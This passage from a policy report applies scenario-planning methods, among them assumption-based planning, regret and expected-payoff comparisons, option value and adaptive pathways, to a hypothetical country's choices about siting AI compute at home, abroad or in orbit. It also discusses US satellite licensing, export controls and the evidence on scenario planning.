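| Sites follow power | Yes: the ministry expects foreign tenants to come for the electricity | Governments and companies choose sites for loyalty, or residents block them |
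| The United States keeps its lead | No: the country would want compute at home anyway | A boom in which most new chips go elsewhere |
| Chips stay under export control | No: looser controls would make chips easier to buy | A Chinese supplier that can match Nvidia |
| The host state can regulate | Yes: control is a main reason to pay for home sites | A foreign government orders an operator to withdraw a model |
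| Orbit stays marginal | Yes: the new power lines have to earn their cost over decades | Launches at $100 per kilogram or less while waits for power on Earth stay long |
| Demand keeps growing | Yes: the plan includes no other use for the buildings | An investment bust, or models that need far less computing |

All six assumptions are vulnerable over ten years, so only the load-bearing test removes any, and it leaves four. If the horizon were 2028, the assumption about orbit would probably drop out too.

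The third row leaves a more important assumption unstated. The plan doesn't need export controls to continue, but while they do, it needs Washington to keep approving chips for this country. That assumption is both load-bearing and vulnerable, since the rules can change suddenly. The November 2026 export rule took effect with almost no notice. A ministry could easily miss this assumption if it checked only those on a standard list.

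If the list of assumptions is still too long, Dewar and colleagues suggest ranking them by risk, which is roughly each assumption's importance multiplied by its chance of failing. Planners who chose the method to avoid estimating probabilities may therefore still need rough estimates.

### Signposts, shaping and hedging

In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book with the same title as the report, Dewar uses a dinner date to explain the last three steps. If your car is unreliable, having it repaired is a shaping action because it makes a breakdown less likely. Asking a neighbour whether you could borrow theirs is a hedging action because you could then still get to the restaurant if yours broke down. A weather forecast is a signpost for a plan to eat outside.

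Useful signposts are clear and hard to fake. Licences and company announcements are therefore poor signposts for orbital compute. The Teledesic satellite network, for example, was licensed but never completed. Repeat flights of the same Starship upper stage would be better evidence, because SpaceX can't fake launches that people can watch.

Shell had done something similar when it considered a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field, off Norway. The investment depended on high gas prices. European countries had informally agreed to buy no more than 35% of their gas from the Soviet Union, but better relations could end that limit and bring prices down. Shell's planners looked for reformers whose rise would be a signpost of this change, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. As hedges, the company worked to cut the platform's cost and avoided buying other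 oil companies at high prices. It also began research on a cleaner, high-performance petrol that it could sell for more if oil became cheap, which Dewar and colleagues class as a shaping action. When oil prices collapsed, Shell could buy reserves at half the price of six months earlier. This success story comes from Peter Schwartz, a former Shell planner, and doesn't test the method.

For the invented country, the last three steps might produce this:

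| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand keeps growing | Share of finished space that tenants have leased | Move public agencies' AI work to the home sites | Route power lines so that towns and factories can use them |
| Washington keeps approving chips | Additions to the American list of countries that need licences | Agree on checks against smuggling | Make essential software run on more than one maker's chips |
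| Orbit stays marginal | Prices that customers pay for launches | None: the country can't affect launch prices | Write data rules that cover satellites as well as buildings |

Some of these actions can wait until a signpost changes, and others need to start now, but that is a separate decision.

There is little evidence on how well Assumption-Based Planning works, because nobody can count the surprises it prevented. Dewar describes a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 seemed to assume that the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was taken aback and agreed to look at some downturns. The market fell before the company had finished, leaving it partly prepared. In the 1993 report, Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method, and propose judging it by whether planners find it useful. This is a weak test, since planners can enjoy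 an exercise that changes nothing. But the first two steps need little more than the plan and some people willing to question it, so they would be worth doing even if they rarely prevented a surprise.

### Robust decision making

A planner who checks assumptions one at a time may miss failures that happen only when several things go wrong together. A computer can search for such combinations. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, RAND, 2003) presents methods for designing near-term plans that hold up across a very wide range of futures, an approach that became known as robust decision making. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) describes it as a combination of Assumption-Based Planning, scenarios, decision analysis and exploratory modelling, which means running a model under many different assumptions.

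The planners first agree on their goals, the options and the main uncertainties. Analysts then run a computer model of one plan hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time. They search the results for conditions that separate the runs in which the plan fails from those in which it succeeds. The planners revise the plan to deal with those conditions, and the analysts test it again. The scenarios in this method describe the conditions in which the plan fails, so they come from the test, whereas participants in a workshop write scenarios before they test the plan.

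*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND tested a plan made by the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in southern California. In 2005 the agency planned to meet growing demand by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water. It had not considered climate change. RAND ran the plan through 200 cases extending to 2030, and the agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% higher than its best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases.

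The analysts varied six factors, and the plan failed mainly when three changes occurred together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the share of rain reaching underground reservoirs fell by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imported water by more than expected. If only one or two of these happened, the plan usually did reasonably well. A manager who tested the changes one at a time could have concluded that the plan was safe.

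| Version of the plan | Cases in which costs were too high, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Original 2005 plan | about 120 |
| Same near-term actions, with a review every five years | about 30 |
| Reviews, plus more recycling and more storage of surplus water | 25 |

Regularly reviewing the plan and correcting it when supply fell too far behind demand helped far more than the extra near-term projects, at least by this measure. The agency chose the third version. The model assumes that managers notice the gap and act on it every time, which a real agency might not do. The analysts ranked the improvements by how difficult they would be to carry out, because they lacked good cost figures. Failure in 120 of 200 cases doesn't mean a 60% chance of failure, because the cases cover a range of assumptions with no probabilities attached.

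Another RAND analysis shows how much an estimate can depend on a political assumption. In 2007 Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would give nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied that assumption and 16 other factors over thousands of runs. The guarantee saved taxpayers money if Congress compensated uninsured owners at almost any level. Planners who treat today's American export policy as fixed until 2036 are making a similar mistake.

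The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages the main dams on the Colorado River, now uses these methods to plan the water supply for about 40 million people. Its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) combined 400 possible sequences of river flow with three starting reservoir levels, giving 1,200 simulations of each option. Analysts ranked the options by the share of futures in which each met a goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month, then looked for the conditions that best predicted failure. One option was likely to miss the Lake Powell goal if the river averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year during a ten-year drought. The driest ten years on record, from 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. Officials can therefore see that the option would probably fail if that decade repeated, without agreeing on how likely another such drought is.

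Despite the analysis, the seven states that share the river failed to agree on long-term rules, so in July 2026 the Bureau of Reclamation proposed a ten-year framework under which it would reset the rules about every two years, within fixed limits. The Bureau's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) explains that analysts had to test a representative version of this option because nobody had written the later rules yet. The results for any plan that proceeds in stages likewise depend partly on guesses about how well officials will decide later.

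Nobody has a model of AI compute as good as the Bureau's model of its reservoirs, because the location of data centres depends on laws, wars and the choices of a few companies, which are harder to predict than water. Existing siting models leave out most of these factors. A ministry could still put rough costs into a spreadsheet and test its plan against the 90 combinations that remained after the consistency checks. The results would be crude, but they might show that the plan does badly in combinations that five scenarios don't cover.

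### A stress test with invented numbers

Suppose the ministry compares its plan to build at home with two alternatives, using the five example scenarios. It has three options:

- Commit to home sites: build the full 1 GW and its power lines now.
- Rely on access abroad: sign long contracts for compute wherever it is cheapest.
- Proceed in stages: reserve land and grid capacity for 1 GW, build a fifth of it, rent the rest for now, and decide on later stages as conditions become clearer.

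Officials score each option out of ten in each scenario for how much useful, dependable compute the country gets for its money. The country and the scores are both invented. The number in brackets is the option's regret, which is the best score in that scenario minus the option's own score.

| Option | American concentration | Dispersal abroad | Separate blocs | Orbital build-out | Demand shortfall | Largest regret |
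|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to home sites | 6 (1) | 5 (3) | 9 (0) | 3 (3) | 1 (5) | 5 |
| Rely on access abroad | 7 (0) | 8 (0) | 1 (8) | 6 (0) | 6 (0) | 8 |
| Proceed in stages | 6 (1) | 6 (2) | 7 (2) | 6 (0) | 5 (1) | 2 |

Home sites are most valuable in the separate-blocs scenario, where foreign suppliers become unreliable, but they stand half empty in the demand-shortfall scenario. Renting abroad works well in four scenarios but fails in separate blocs, because some contracts are with countries in the other bloc and suppliers in friendly countries serve their own customers first. Staging does fairly well in every scenario, though it is never the sole best option.

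A common rule for choosing without probabilities is to pick the option whose largest regret is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed it in the early 1950s. By this rule, staging is the best choice, with a largest regret of 2, compared with 5 for home sites and 8 for access abroad.

### Adding probabilities

The regret rule gives the separate-blocs scenario the same weight whether its probability is 1% or 60%. Planners disagree about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios, but they can try different probabilities to see which ones would change their choice.

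Let *p* be the chance of separate blocs, and suppose the other four scenarios share the remaining probability equally. An option's expected payoff is its average score, weighted by these chances. In the other four scenarios, home sites score 15 points in total, access abroad 27 and staging 23. Dividing by four gives:

- Home sites: 9*p* + 3.75(1 − *p*)
- Access abroad: 1*p* + 6.75(1 − *p*)
- Staging: 7*p* + 5.75(1 − *p*)

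Staging scores 6 points more than access abroad in the separate-blocs scenario and an average of 1 point less in the other scenarios, so it is better than access abroad when 6*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/7. It scores 2 points less than home sites in the separate-blocs scenario and an average of 2 points more in the others, so it is better than home sites when 2(1 − *p*) > 2*p*, or when *p* is below 1/2.

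Staging has the highest expected payoff if the chance of separate blocs is between about 14% and 50%. Renting abroad is best below that range, and building at home is best above it. The range is wide enough that officials could disagree strongly about the future and still choose staging. If all five scenarios are equally likely, staging has an expected payoff of 6.0, compared with 5.6 for renting abroad and 4.8 for building at home.

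### A small cost of delay

That result assumes the scores already include every cost of building in stages. But contractors may charge more for several small projects than for one large one, and each new stage could bring another wait for permits or equipment. In the Carnegie model, opening a year late cost an American data centre about 5% of its lifetime value. Suppose delay takes one point off staging's score in every scenario except demand shortfall, where waiting also keeps the country from building too much.

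Staging now scores 5, 5, 6, 5 and 5. Its largest regret rises to 3, still the lowest of the three plans. Its expected payoff is now 6*p* + 5(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of separate blocs. It beats access abroad only when 5*p* > 1.75(1 − *p*), or *p* is above about 26%, and it beats home sites only when 1.25(1 − *p*) > 3*p*, or *p* is below about 29%. Staging therefore has the highest expected payoff only when *p* is between about 26% and 29%, and nobody can estimate *p* that precisely. If all five scenarios are equally likely, access abroad now has a higher expected payoff than staging, 5.6 compared with 5.2.

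Other delay costs show how far the two rules can diverge:

| Points lost to delay in the first four scenarios | Staging's largest regret | Chance of separate blocs at which staging has the highest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 14% to 50% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 20% to 39% |
| 1 | 3 | 26% to 29% |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | none |
| 2.5 | 4.5 | none |

If the penalty for delay exceeds about 1.1 points, staging never has the highest expected payoff, whatever the probability of separate blocs, as long as the other scenarios remain equally likely. But staging still ranks first under the regret rule until the penalty reaches 3 points. At a penalty of 2.5 points, it ranks first even though it scores lower than access abroad in four of the five scenarios, by as much as 4.5 points.

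### Why the regret rule needs care

The regret rule considers only each option's worst case, so one or two scenarios can decide the result. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, examines choices of quantity, such as how many power stations to build, where costs rise ever more steeply on either side of the best amount. The paper shows that two extreme scenarios always determine the answer in such cases. Changing the other scenarios doesn't affect it unless one becomes more extreme than those two.

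Zachary's main example is a 2015 report by National Grid, which recommended how much generating capacity Britain should secure for the winter of 2019–20. National Grid used 19 scenarios and variants, but two minor variants, one with low demand and one with a cold winter, effectively determined the answer. The regret rule gave 47.8 GW, and giving all 19 an equal probability would have given 48.0 GW, so the choice of rule hardly mattered. Zachary attributes this to the scenarios being fairly evenly spaced, with cost curves of nearly the same shape. The choice of rule does matter for the invented country, because its three options fail in different ways.

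The result in the country's table depends mostly on two scenarios, separate blocs and demand shortfall. Without separate blocs, access abroad would be the best or equal best option in every remaining scenario, so it would win with zero regret. Without demand shortfall, staging would still win, but a one-point penalty for delay would leave it tied with home sites. The team that chose the scenarios may therefore have influenced the decision more than the minister who picked the option.

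Adding another option can also change the ranking of those already in the table, which Zachary calls a "dubious property". Suppose someone proposes to abandon the project and spend the money on hospitals. The officials give this 10 points in a demand shortfall and 2 in every other scenario. The best score in a demand shortfall is now 10, which raises the largest regret for home sites from 5 to 9. The largest regret for access abroad stays at 8, so it moves ahead of home sites, although neither option's scores have changed. Expected payoffs avoid this problem, since each option's average depends only on its own scores.

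Both rules depend on the invented scores. The country is an American ally and might keep some foreign access in separate blocs, so a different official could reasonably give access abroad 4 points in that scenario instead of 1. Even with no penalty for delay, staging would then have the highest expected payoff only if the chance of separate blocs were at least 25%, instead of 14%. The scores also treat every point as equally valuable. If a score of 1 means that hospitals lose software they need to treat patients, the step from 1 to 2 could matter much more than the step from 8 to 9.

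The choice of options also favours staging. Home sites and access abroad are both all-or-nothing, while staging combines parts of each. A compromise with no very low scores will usually have low regret, and its designer can see in which scenarios the other options score badly. A fairer test would let supporters of each option improve it before anyone compares the scores.

Those who prefer renting could add a small emergency reserve of compute at home. Suppose this raises their score in separate blocs from 1 to 5 and lowers it by one point in each of the other scenarios. Their option then scores 6, 7, 5, 5 and 5. With a one-point penalty on staging for delay, renting with a reserve has the highest expected payoff when the chance of separate blocs is between 20% and 33%. This includes the whole narrow range in which staging came first, so staging no longer comes first at any value of *p*. Staging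 is still the better choice under the regret rule, because its largest regret is 3, compared with 4 for renting with a reserve.

These scores are as invented as the first set, so the ministry shouldn't simply switch to renting with a reserve. It should find out what building in stages would cost, which suppliers could cut it off, and how much compute its hospitals would need in an emergency. The answers could change the decision, whichever rule the ministry uses.

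## Which decisions can scenarios inform before anything is bought?

The invented ministry would have to make several decisions just to get those answers. It could pay for a study of what hospitals need in an emergency, reserve a site while the study runs, or hire someone who understands American export law. None of these decisions would commit the ministry to a contract for compute.

### Four kinds of early decision

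An early decision can keep an option open, create knowledge, set rules, or build the government's capacity to act.

| Decision | What it does | Who usually takes it | How reversible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve land near a substation | Keeps an option open | Local or regional government | Easy to release, though nobody could use the land in the meantime |
| Plan a power-line corridor or hold a grid connection | Keeps an option open | Energy ministry, regulator and grid operator | Easy before construction, very hard afterwards |
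| Run a pilot or fund research | Creates knowledge | Research funder or the ministry that would use the service | Ends on schedule |
| Write licensing rules or reporting duties | Sets rules | Legislature or regulator | The rules can change, but licences already granted usually continue |
| Adopt a position for a treaty conference | Sets rules | Foreign ministry and radio regulator | Easy until the conference, then fixed for years |
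| Hire and train regulators | Builds capacity | Legislature, through the budget | Quick to cut, slow to rebuild |

Before reserving a site, a planner can ask in which scenarios anyone would build on it. A pilot is worth paying for only if some possible result would change a later choice. For a proposed rule, such as a data law that depends on where the servers are, the planner can look for a scenario in which the government couldn't enforce it. Staffing is the easiest decision, because a government needs people who understand power markets and export licences in all five example scenarios.

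How others respond to a decision also affects how easily it can be reversed. A ministry can quickly grant a company the right to a grid connection, but withdrawing that right is much harder once the company has borrowed against it.

### Japan's grid plan

Japan's draft plan for 20 GW of data centres needs power lines and substations years before it needs chips. In *Data centers in space*, the property firm JLL puts the wait for a grid connection at up to ten years in Tokyo, compared with two in Mumbai. A developer who joined a ten-year queue now would get power at the end of 2036, after the target date. The plan therefore depends on officials shortening the queue or steering developers away from Tokyo, and they intend to try both.

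Japan's government has used scenarios in its long-range energy planning. The outlook published with its Seventh Strategic Energy Plan in February 2025 includes several for fiscal 2040, which differ mainly in which clean technologies become cheap enough for wide use. The government expects electricity generation to reach 1.1 to 1.2 trillion kilowatt-hours that year, up from about 985 billion in fiscal 2023, partly because of data centres and chip factories.

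At two-thirds of full load, 20 GW of data centres would use about 117 billion kilowatt-hours a year, as much as the whole increase at the low end of the outlook's range. The scenarios therefore explored how Japan might generate its electricity, but only weakly tested whether the data centres would come. The December draft, as AsiaOne reported it, sets a single capacity target. It rests on the assumptions that demand will keep growing and that orbital data centres will stay marginal. Officials could compare the lines they would want for 5 GW with those they would want for 20 GW, and start with those on both lists.

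### A military pilot in orbit

In June 2026 Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, introduced a bill to test orbital data centres for military use. The U.S. Senate's *NEW HORIZON Act* (2026), or S. 4693, would require the Pentagon to start a pilot within a year of the bill becoming law. The pilot would use commercial services for real missions, such as processing intelligence or tracking objects in space. It would be part of the Hybrid Space Architecture, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Senators Want Pentagon to Tap in to Commercial On-Orbit Data Centers* describes as an experimental project to link commercial and military communications satellites in several orbits. Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican, offered the same text in the House as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*.

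The bill's stated purpose is to evaluate these services "before any broader adoption or sustained acquisition". The Pentagon would buy some computing time for the pilot, but Congress would get a briefing before deciding on anything larger, and authority for the pilot would end after five years. The pilot is a sensible way to learn about these services because the decision it should inform is clear from the start.

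The dates are less sensible, because the briefing is due by 31 December 2028 no matter when the bill passes. If it became law at the end of 2026, the pilot would have to begin by the end of 2027, leaving a year for results. If it passed a year later, the Pentagon could start the pilot as late as the day the briefing was due.

The bill also leaves out two of the most useful measurements. It covers military usefulness, delay, security and resilience, but does not require the Pentagon to compare the cost of orbital compute with the cost of doing the same work on the ground, or to report how often chips and satellites fail. Cost estimates depend heavily on those failure rates. The briefing would go to the congressional defence committees, so planners elsewhere might not see the results.

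S. 4693 treats the future of orbital compute as an open question but assumes that several companies will soon have services to sell. In the bill, "scenarios" means military missions on which to try the service. Its sponsors did not set out alternative futures, and the Pentagon would not have to consider any, but officials could easily add some. For example, they could ask whether the pilot's results would still justify a purchase if SpaceX were the only supplier.

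### Faster satellite licences

In July 2026 the FCC replaced its satellite licensing rules. Its order, *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), creates what the agency calls a "default to yes" review. Staff will presume that an application serves the public interest if it complies with the rules, and will look more closely only at certain matters, such as foreign ownership. Most licences will last 20 years.

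An operator that wants protected status in shared radio bands can join an annual application round. It must then post a $10 million bond, which shrinks as the operator launches satellites and reaches zero when 90% of them are up. It has six years to launch half the system and nine to launch all of it, according to DLA Piper's *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process* (2026). An operator outside these rounds posts no bond and has seven years to launch one satellite, nine to launch a tenth of the system, 12 to launch half and 14 to finish. Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports that SpaceX's Starmind licence follows this looser timetable, with the first satellite due by 2033.

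Such a licence is an option that costs the operator very little to hold. The $10 million bond is about 0.03% of the $35 billion that Parrack and Moorhouse estimate for a gigawatt of orbital compute at $100 per kilogram, although the FCC expects the bond to discourage speculative applications.

The FCC will also let companies submit filings to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, before they apply for a satellite licence. These filings are options too, because they don't guarantee a right to operate, but later applicants for the same frequencies must coordinate with whoever filed first. New Space Economy reports that Chinese organisations filed for 193,428 satellites at the end of 2025.

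The reform rests on the belief that the United States can keep its lead in space by licensing faster than other countries. That fits the orbital build-out scenario well. In the separate-blocs scenario, a fast American licence would be worth less, because some governments would not accept services from the satellites. In its introduction to the order, the FCC justifies the reform with goals such as speed and flexibility and notes comments from about 86 parties, but does not compare alternative futures. The order also has a regulatory impact analysis, but officials can weigh costs and benefits while considering only one future.

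The FCC (2026) completed the overhaul in roughly 18 months, so a later commission could rewrite the rules just as quickly. A licence granted in 2027 could still run until 2047. Congress could also intervene. Akin's *Space Law, Regulation and Policy Update* reports that the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House science committee asked the FCC to postpone its vote on the order, because they thought the agency might be exceeding its legal authority. The commissioners approved the order 3–0 the next day.

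The FCC has not yet decided whether every satellite it licenses should have a control point in the United States, and it has asked for comments. A US control point would make it easier for American authorities to order a shutdown, so a foreign government that expects to depend on these satellites has a reason to comment now.

### Positions for the 2027 radio conference

The World Radiocommunication Conference revises the treaty on the use of radio frequencies about every four years. The next one is in Shanghai in 2027, so a government that misses its chance there may have to wait until about 2031, when the period covered by the five scenarios begins.

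The American position starts as two sets of views, one drafted by an FCC committee of more than 40 industry representatives and the other by federal agencies, according to Calabrese's (2026) testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee. The FCC and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages the government's own use of frequencies, then reconcile them and send the result to the State Department. Companies do not always agree. In August 2026 the FCC published two rival views on one item, with Boeing and Lockheed Martin on one side and the large mobile phone companies on the other. By late November the government had settled its positions on 20 agenda items, according to a headline carried alongside SatNews' *FCC Authorizes SpaceX Starmind Constellation* (2026).

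Several agenda items for the 2027 World Radiocommunication Conference (WRC-27) could affect orbital compute, though none is about data centres. ICLE, an American think tank that favours more spectrum for satellites, points to three that could open 11,000 megahertz for ground stations serving low-orbit satellites. Iran and Russia back another, on stopping satellite companies from serving a country without its permission. Some operators also want the conference to relax limits on the power of low-orbit transmissions, but Via Satellite's *China's Home Field Advantage at WRC-27 Worries US Operators* (2026) reports that this is not on the formal agenda. Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Should Prioritize Satellite Spectrum Sharing at WRC, Groups Say* (2026) quotes experts who expect its absence from the agenda to make any change difficult.

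These positions assume that satellites will communicate with the ground mainly by radio. Starmind is supposed to send nearly all its data by laser, which the conference does not regulate. If lasers work well, a government could win every vote in Shanghai and still gain little control over orbital compute. The same votes would matter a great deal if clouds and a shortage of ground stations forced operators back to radio. A planner could test a national position against both cases in a morning. The process Calabrese describes, in which officials reconcile the interests of companies and agencies, has no step for testing a position against different futures.

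### People who can regulate

The US Office of Space Commerce has proposed a voluntary certificate for new activities in space, including orbital computing, that would combine checks on safety, national security and treaty obligations in one review. Akin reports that the Trump administration requested $11 million for the office in fiscal 2027, while the House spending bill would give it $50 million and the Senate bill $60 million. With only $11 million, the office might not have enough staff to carry out the reviews it has proposed.

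Regulators need experienced staff as well as money. The same newsletter announces that a lawyer who led satellite licensing at the FCC has joined Akin, which advises space companies. A government can restore a budget in a year, but replacing someone with that experience takes longer. A small team that understands orbital computing would cost little, and its members could work on other space licences if the satellites never came.

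### The value of waiting

Most decisions that keep an option open cost something now and may save much more later. Suppose a data centre site costs 100 to develop and will turn out to be worth either 160 or 20, with equal chance. If the owner builds now, the expected result is:

½ × 160 + ½ × 20 − 100 = −10

Now suppose the owner can reserve the site for 15 and wait until the prospects are clear. If they are good, the owner builds and makes 60. If they are bad, the owner walks away. The expected result is:

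½ × (160 − 100) − 15 = +15

The site is no better than before. The gain of 25 comes entirely from avoiding the bad investment.

The owner can also lose the site while waiting, since a rival may take the grid connection or the local council may change its mind. If this happens with probability *q*, the expected result is 30(1 − *q*) − 15, which is positive only if *q* is below one half. The owner needs the site only when prospects are good, so *q* is the chance of losing it in a boom. Rivals want the site most then, so an estimate based on quiet years will be too low.

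The chance of good prospects matters as well:

| Chance that prospects are good | Build now | Reserve the site, with no risk of losing it | Reserve the site, with a 25% risk of losing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −45 | 0 | −4 |
| 50% | −10 | 15 | 8 |
| 75% | 25 | 30 | 19 |
| 90% | 46 | 39 | 26 |

If there is no risk of losing the site, waiting is better than building until the chance of good prospects passes about 81%. A 25% risk of losing the site lowers that threshold to about 68%. A ministry that is fairly confident about demand and has rivals for the same power may therefore be right to build at once.

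The calculation also assumes that the owner will eventually know for certain whether prospects are good. If the owner instead relies on a signpost that is right with probability *a*, whether prospects are good or bad, the expected result of waiting at even odds becomes 70*a* − 55. The signpost has to be right about 79% of the time before the reservation is worth buying, and at 80% the expected result is only 1.

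### Planning by pathways

A single option covers one decision. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method for planning a sequence of decisions. It combines two earlier approaches. One uses signposts, much as Assumption-Based Planning does, and the other maps the order in which planners could move from one action to the next.

Planners first define what they need to achieve and list the actions that could achieve it. They then work out the conditions under which each action would no longer be good enough, called its tipping point. They use scenarios to estimate when each tipping point would be reached, since the same one can come early in one future and late in another. They then draw the actions as lines on a chart like a metro map. Each line ends at the action's tipping point, and stations mark where planners can switch to another line.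 They choose a route, decide which actions to take now to keep the other routes open, and agree on what to monitor.

The best-known plan of this kind, the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2012), covers the flood defences that protect about 1.4 million people in and around London, including the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates in use since 1982. The agency's main assumption was a sea-level rise of about 90 centimetres by 2100, but it designed the plan to cope with a rise in extreme water levels of up to 2.7 metres.

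The agency identified several options for future flood defence without choosing a replacement for the barrier. These include improving the existing gates, storing flood water, building a new barrier downstream, and closing the river with a permanent barrage and locks. Each could cope with a different rise in water levels. In the meantime, the agency maintains and raises the existing defences and asks councils to keep land free for larger ones.

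The agency expects the barrier to be adequate until about 2070 and allows roughly 30 years to design, approve and build whatever follows, so the big decision is due by about 2040. If the sea rose faster and the barrier were adequate only until 2060, the decision would be due in 2030, but the list of possibilities would stay the same.

The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences and how often it closes the barrier, and reviews the whole plan every ten years. As a result of the first full review, it brought forward the date for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. The expensive choice is still more than a decade away, and nobody yet knows whether a future government will make it on time.

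The invented country could draw a similar map. The map would start with the staged option and branch into three routes, which are building more at home, continuing to rent abroad, and buying compute in orbit. Releasing the reserved land for housing would permanently rule out building more at home. Building every power line now would keep all three routes open but use up most of the money.

The method is harder to use for compute than for the Thames. The sea rises slowly, and its level doesn't depend on the Environment Agency's plans. Launch prices and export rules can change within months, and companies respond to what governments do. If a ministry announced that it would stop building power lines once launches reached a certain price, SpaceX would have a reason to offer that price for a while. The ministry also controls far less than the Environment Agency does, because the US government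 and a few companies decide when some of its routes open or close.

### Signposts and triggers for compute

A trigger has to leave enough time for the decision it sets off. Suppose a law on data processed in satellites takes three years to draft and pass, and the ministry wants it in force when launches cost $250 per kilogram. If the price falls by nearly 30% a year, the rate needed to reach $100 by the end of 2034, it will be about $690 three years before it reaches $250. The ministry should therefore start drafting at around $700. JLL recommends watching for $500, which would give only two years' warning.

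Launch cost per kilogram also needs a careful definition. JLL puts the current cost on SpaceX's Falcon 9 at $2,700 per kilogram, well above other analysts' figures. Some estimates divide a rocket's list price by its maximum payload, although few customers use the full capacity. The most useful measure is what outside customers paid over the past year, divided by the mass they launched. Many contracts are private, so the ministry would have to ask its own satellite companies what they paid.

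The triggers in this table are examples for the invented country. A larger country, or one with its own rockets, would set different ones.

| Measure | Value in December 2026 | Trigger | Assumption affected | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch price that outside customers pay | About $1,500 per kg | $700; then $250 for a full year | Orbit stays marginal | At $700, start drafting data law for satellites; at $250, stop approving power lines that only data centres would use |
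| AI compute in service in orbit | Test satellites, well under 0.01 GW | 0.1 GW running for a year | Orbit stays marginal | Obtain data on failures and try a service that hospitals could do without |
| Wait for a grid connection in the United States | Five to seven years in Northern Virginia | Under three years | Sites follow power, which brings foreign tenants here | Build later stages only for domestic users |
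| American export rules | Extra licences for five more countries since November, this one not among them | Washington proposes adding this country, or its licences take six months longer than usual | Washington keeps approving chips | Bring forward the emergency reserve of compute at home |
| Foreign recognition of registry jurisdiction | Unsettled; the draft EU Space Act could require EU registration for some data services | A large market makes its own registry a condition of sale | The host state can regulate | Agree on inspection and shutdown terms before public bodies buy orbital services |
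| Growth in data centres' electricity use worldwide | The IEA's projection implies about 14% a year to 2030 | Below 7% for two years running | Demand keeps growing | Offer reserved grid capacity to towns and factories |

Launch price and compute in service should be considered together because either could mislead on its own. SpaceX might keep charging others $1,500 while launching its own data centres for far less, and the ministry would not see that lower cost in the price. A company might also put a few hundred megawatts into orbit at a loss to impress investors. If both triggers were met within a year of each other, the evidence would be much stronger.

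Recognition of registry jurisdiction (a country's legal authority over the satellites it registers) is the hardest to measure, because it will probably emerge from several small disputes. The FCC is considering whether to treat foreign satellite operators as their governments treat American ones. If it adopts that policy and the EU keeps its registration requirement, each side could restrict the other's services without any court ruling on who has jurisdiction over a satellite.

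Export rules give the least warning. The November rule showed that a ministry that waited for publication would have almost no time to react. Delays in its own companies' licences would probably appear earlier. The ministry should respond to those delays with an emergency reserve, even if they are often a false alarm, because a reserve costs far less than losing essential services. It should require much stronger evidence before cancelling a power line, because restarting the project could mean rejoining the queue.

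## Does scenario planning improve long-range decisions?

The hypothetical ministry would spend months on its scenarios, scores and triggers, but nobody has shown that such work leads to better decisions ten years later. Researchers have mostly tested smaller effects, such as whether scenarios make people less sure of themselves or change their minds. They do change people's minds, though not always for the better.

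It would be very hard to test directly whether scenario planning improves long-range decisions. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, point out that planners practise the method in different ways, companies rarely publish their strategies, and the outcome of a decision depends on much more than how it was made. They mention one study in which companies that used scenarios grew faster and made more profit, but strong companies may be more likely to plan this way. Shell used scenarios to prepare for the 1973 oil shock, but that is a single case.

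Reviews since 2020 have continued to find little robust evidence that scenario planning works. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, conclude that most of the literature explains how to plan with scenarios and asserts that it works, but rarely offers such evidence. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, cite a count of 23 distinct ways to create scenarios, few of which anyone has tested. Because these methods differ, evidence that one works, such as the two-axis grid, would be weak evidence that another works, such as morphological analysis.

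### Confidence and choices

In 1993, Paul Schoemaker ran one of the first experiments on scenario planning. He asked MBA students to estimate quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share, with a range around each estimate, before and after they worked with scenarios. Their ranges became wider, which is usually an improvement because most people's ranges are too narrow. But Schoemaker had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges on a second look even without the scenarios.

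Kuhn and Sniezek did use a control group in 1996 and found the opposite. Psychology students who read scenarios became more confident in their forecasts of social trends five decades ahead, including Chicago's murder rate. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because of the control group or because of how well the students knew their subjects.

Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when someone presents the same facts as gains or as losses. Scenario planning reduced the bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. However, according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated their own decisions. *Overcoming strategic persistence* reports another experiment, in which players of a business game had to change strategy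 to succeed. Those who imagined several futures were more likely to switch, though the effect depended on how well they had been doing before.

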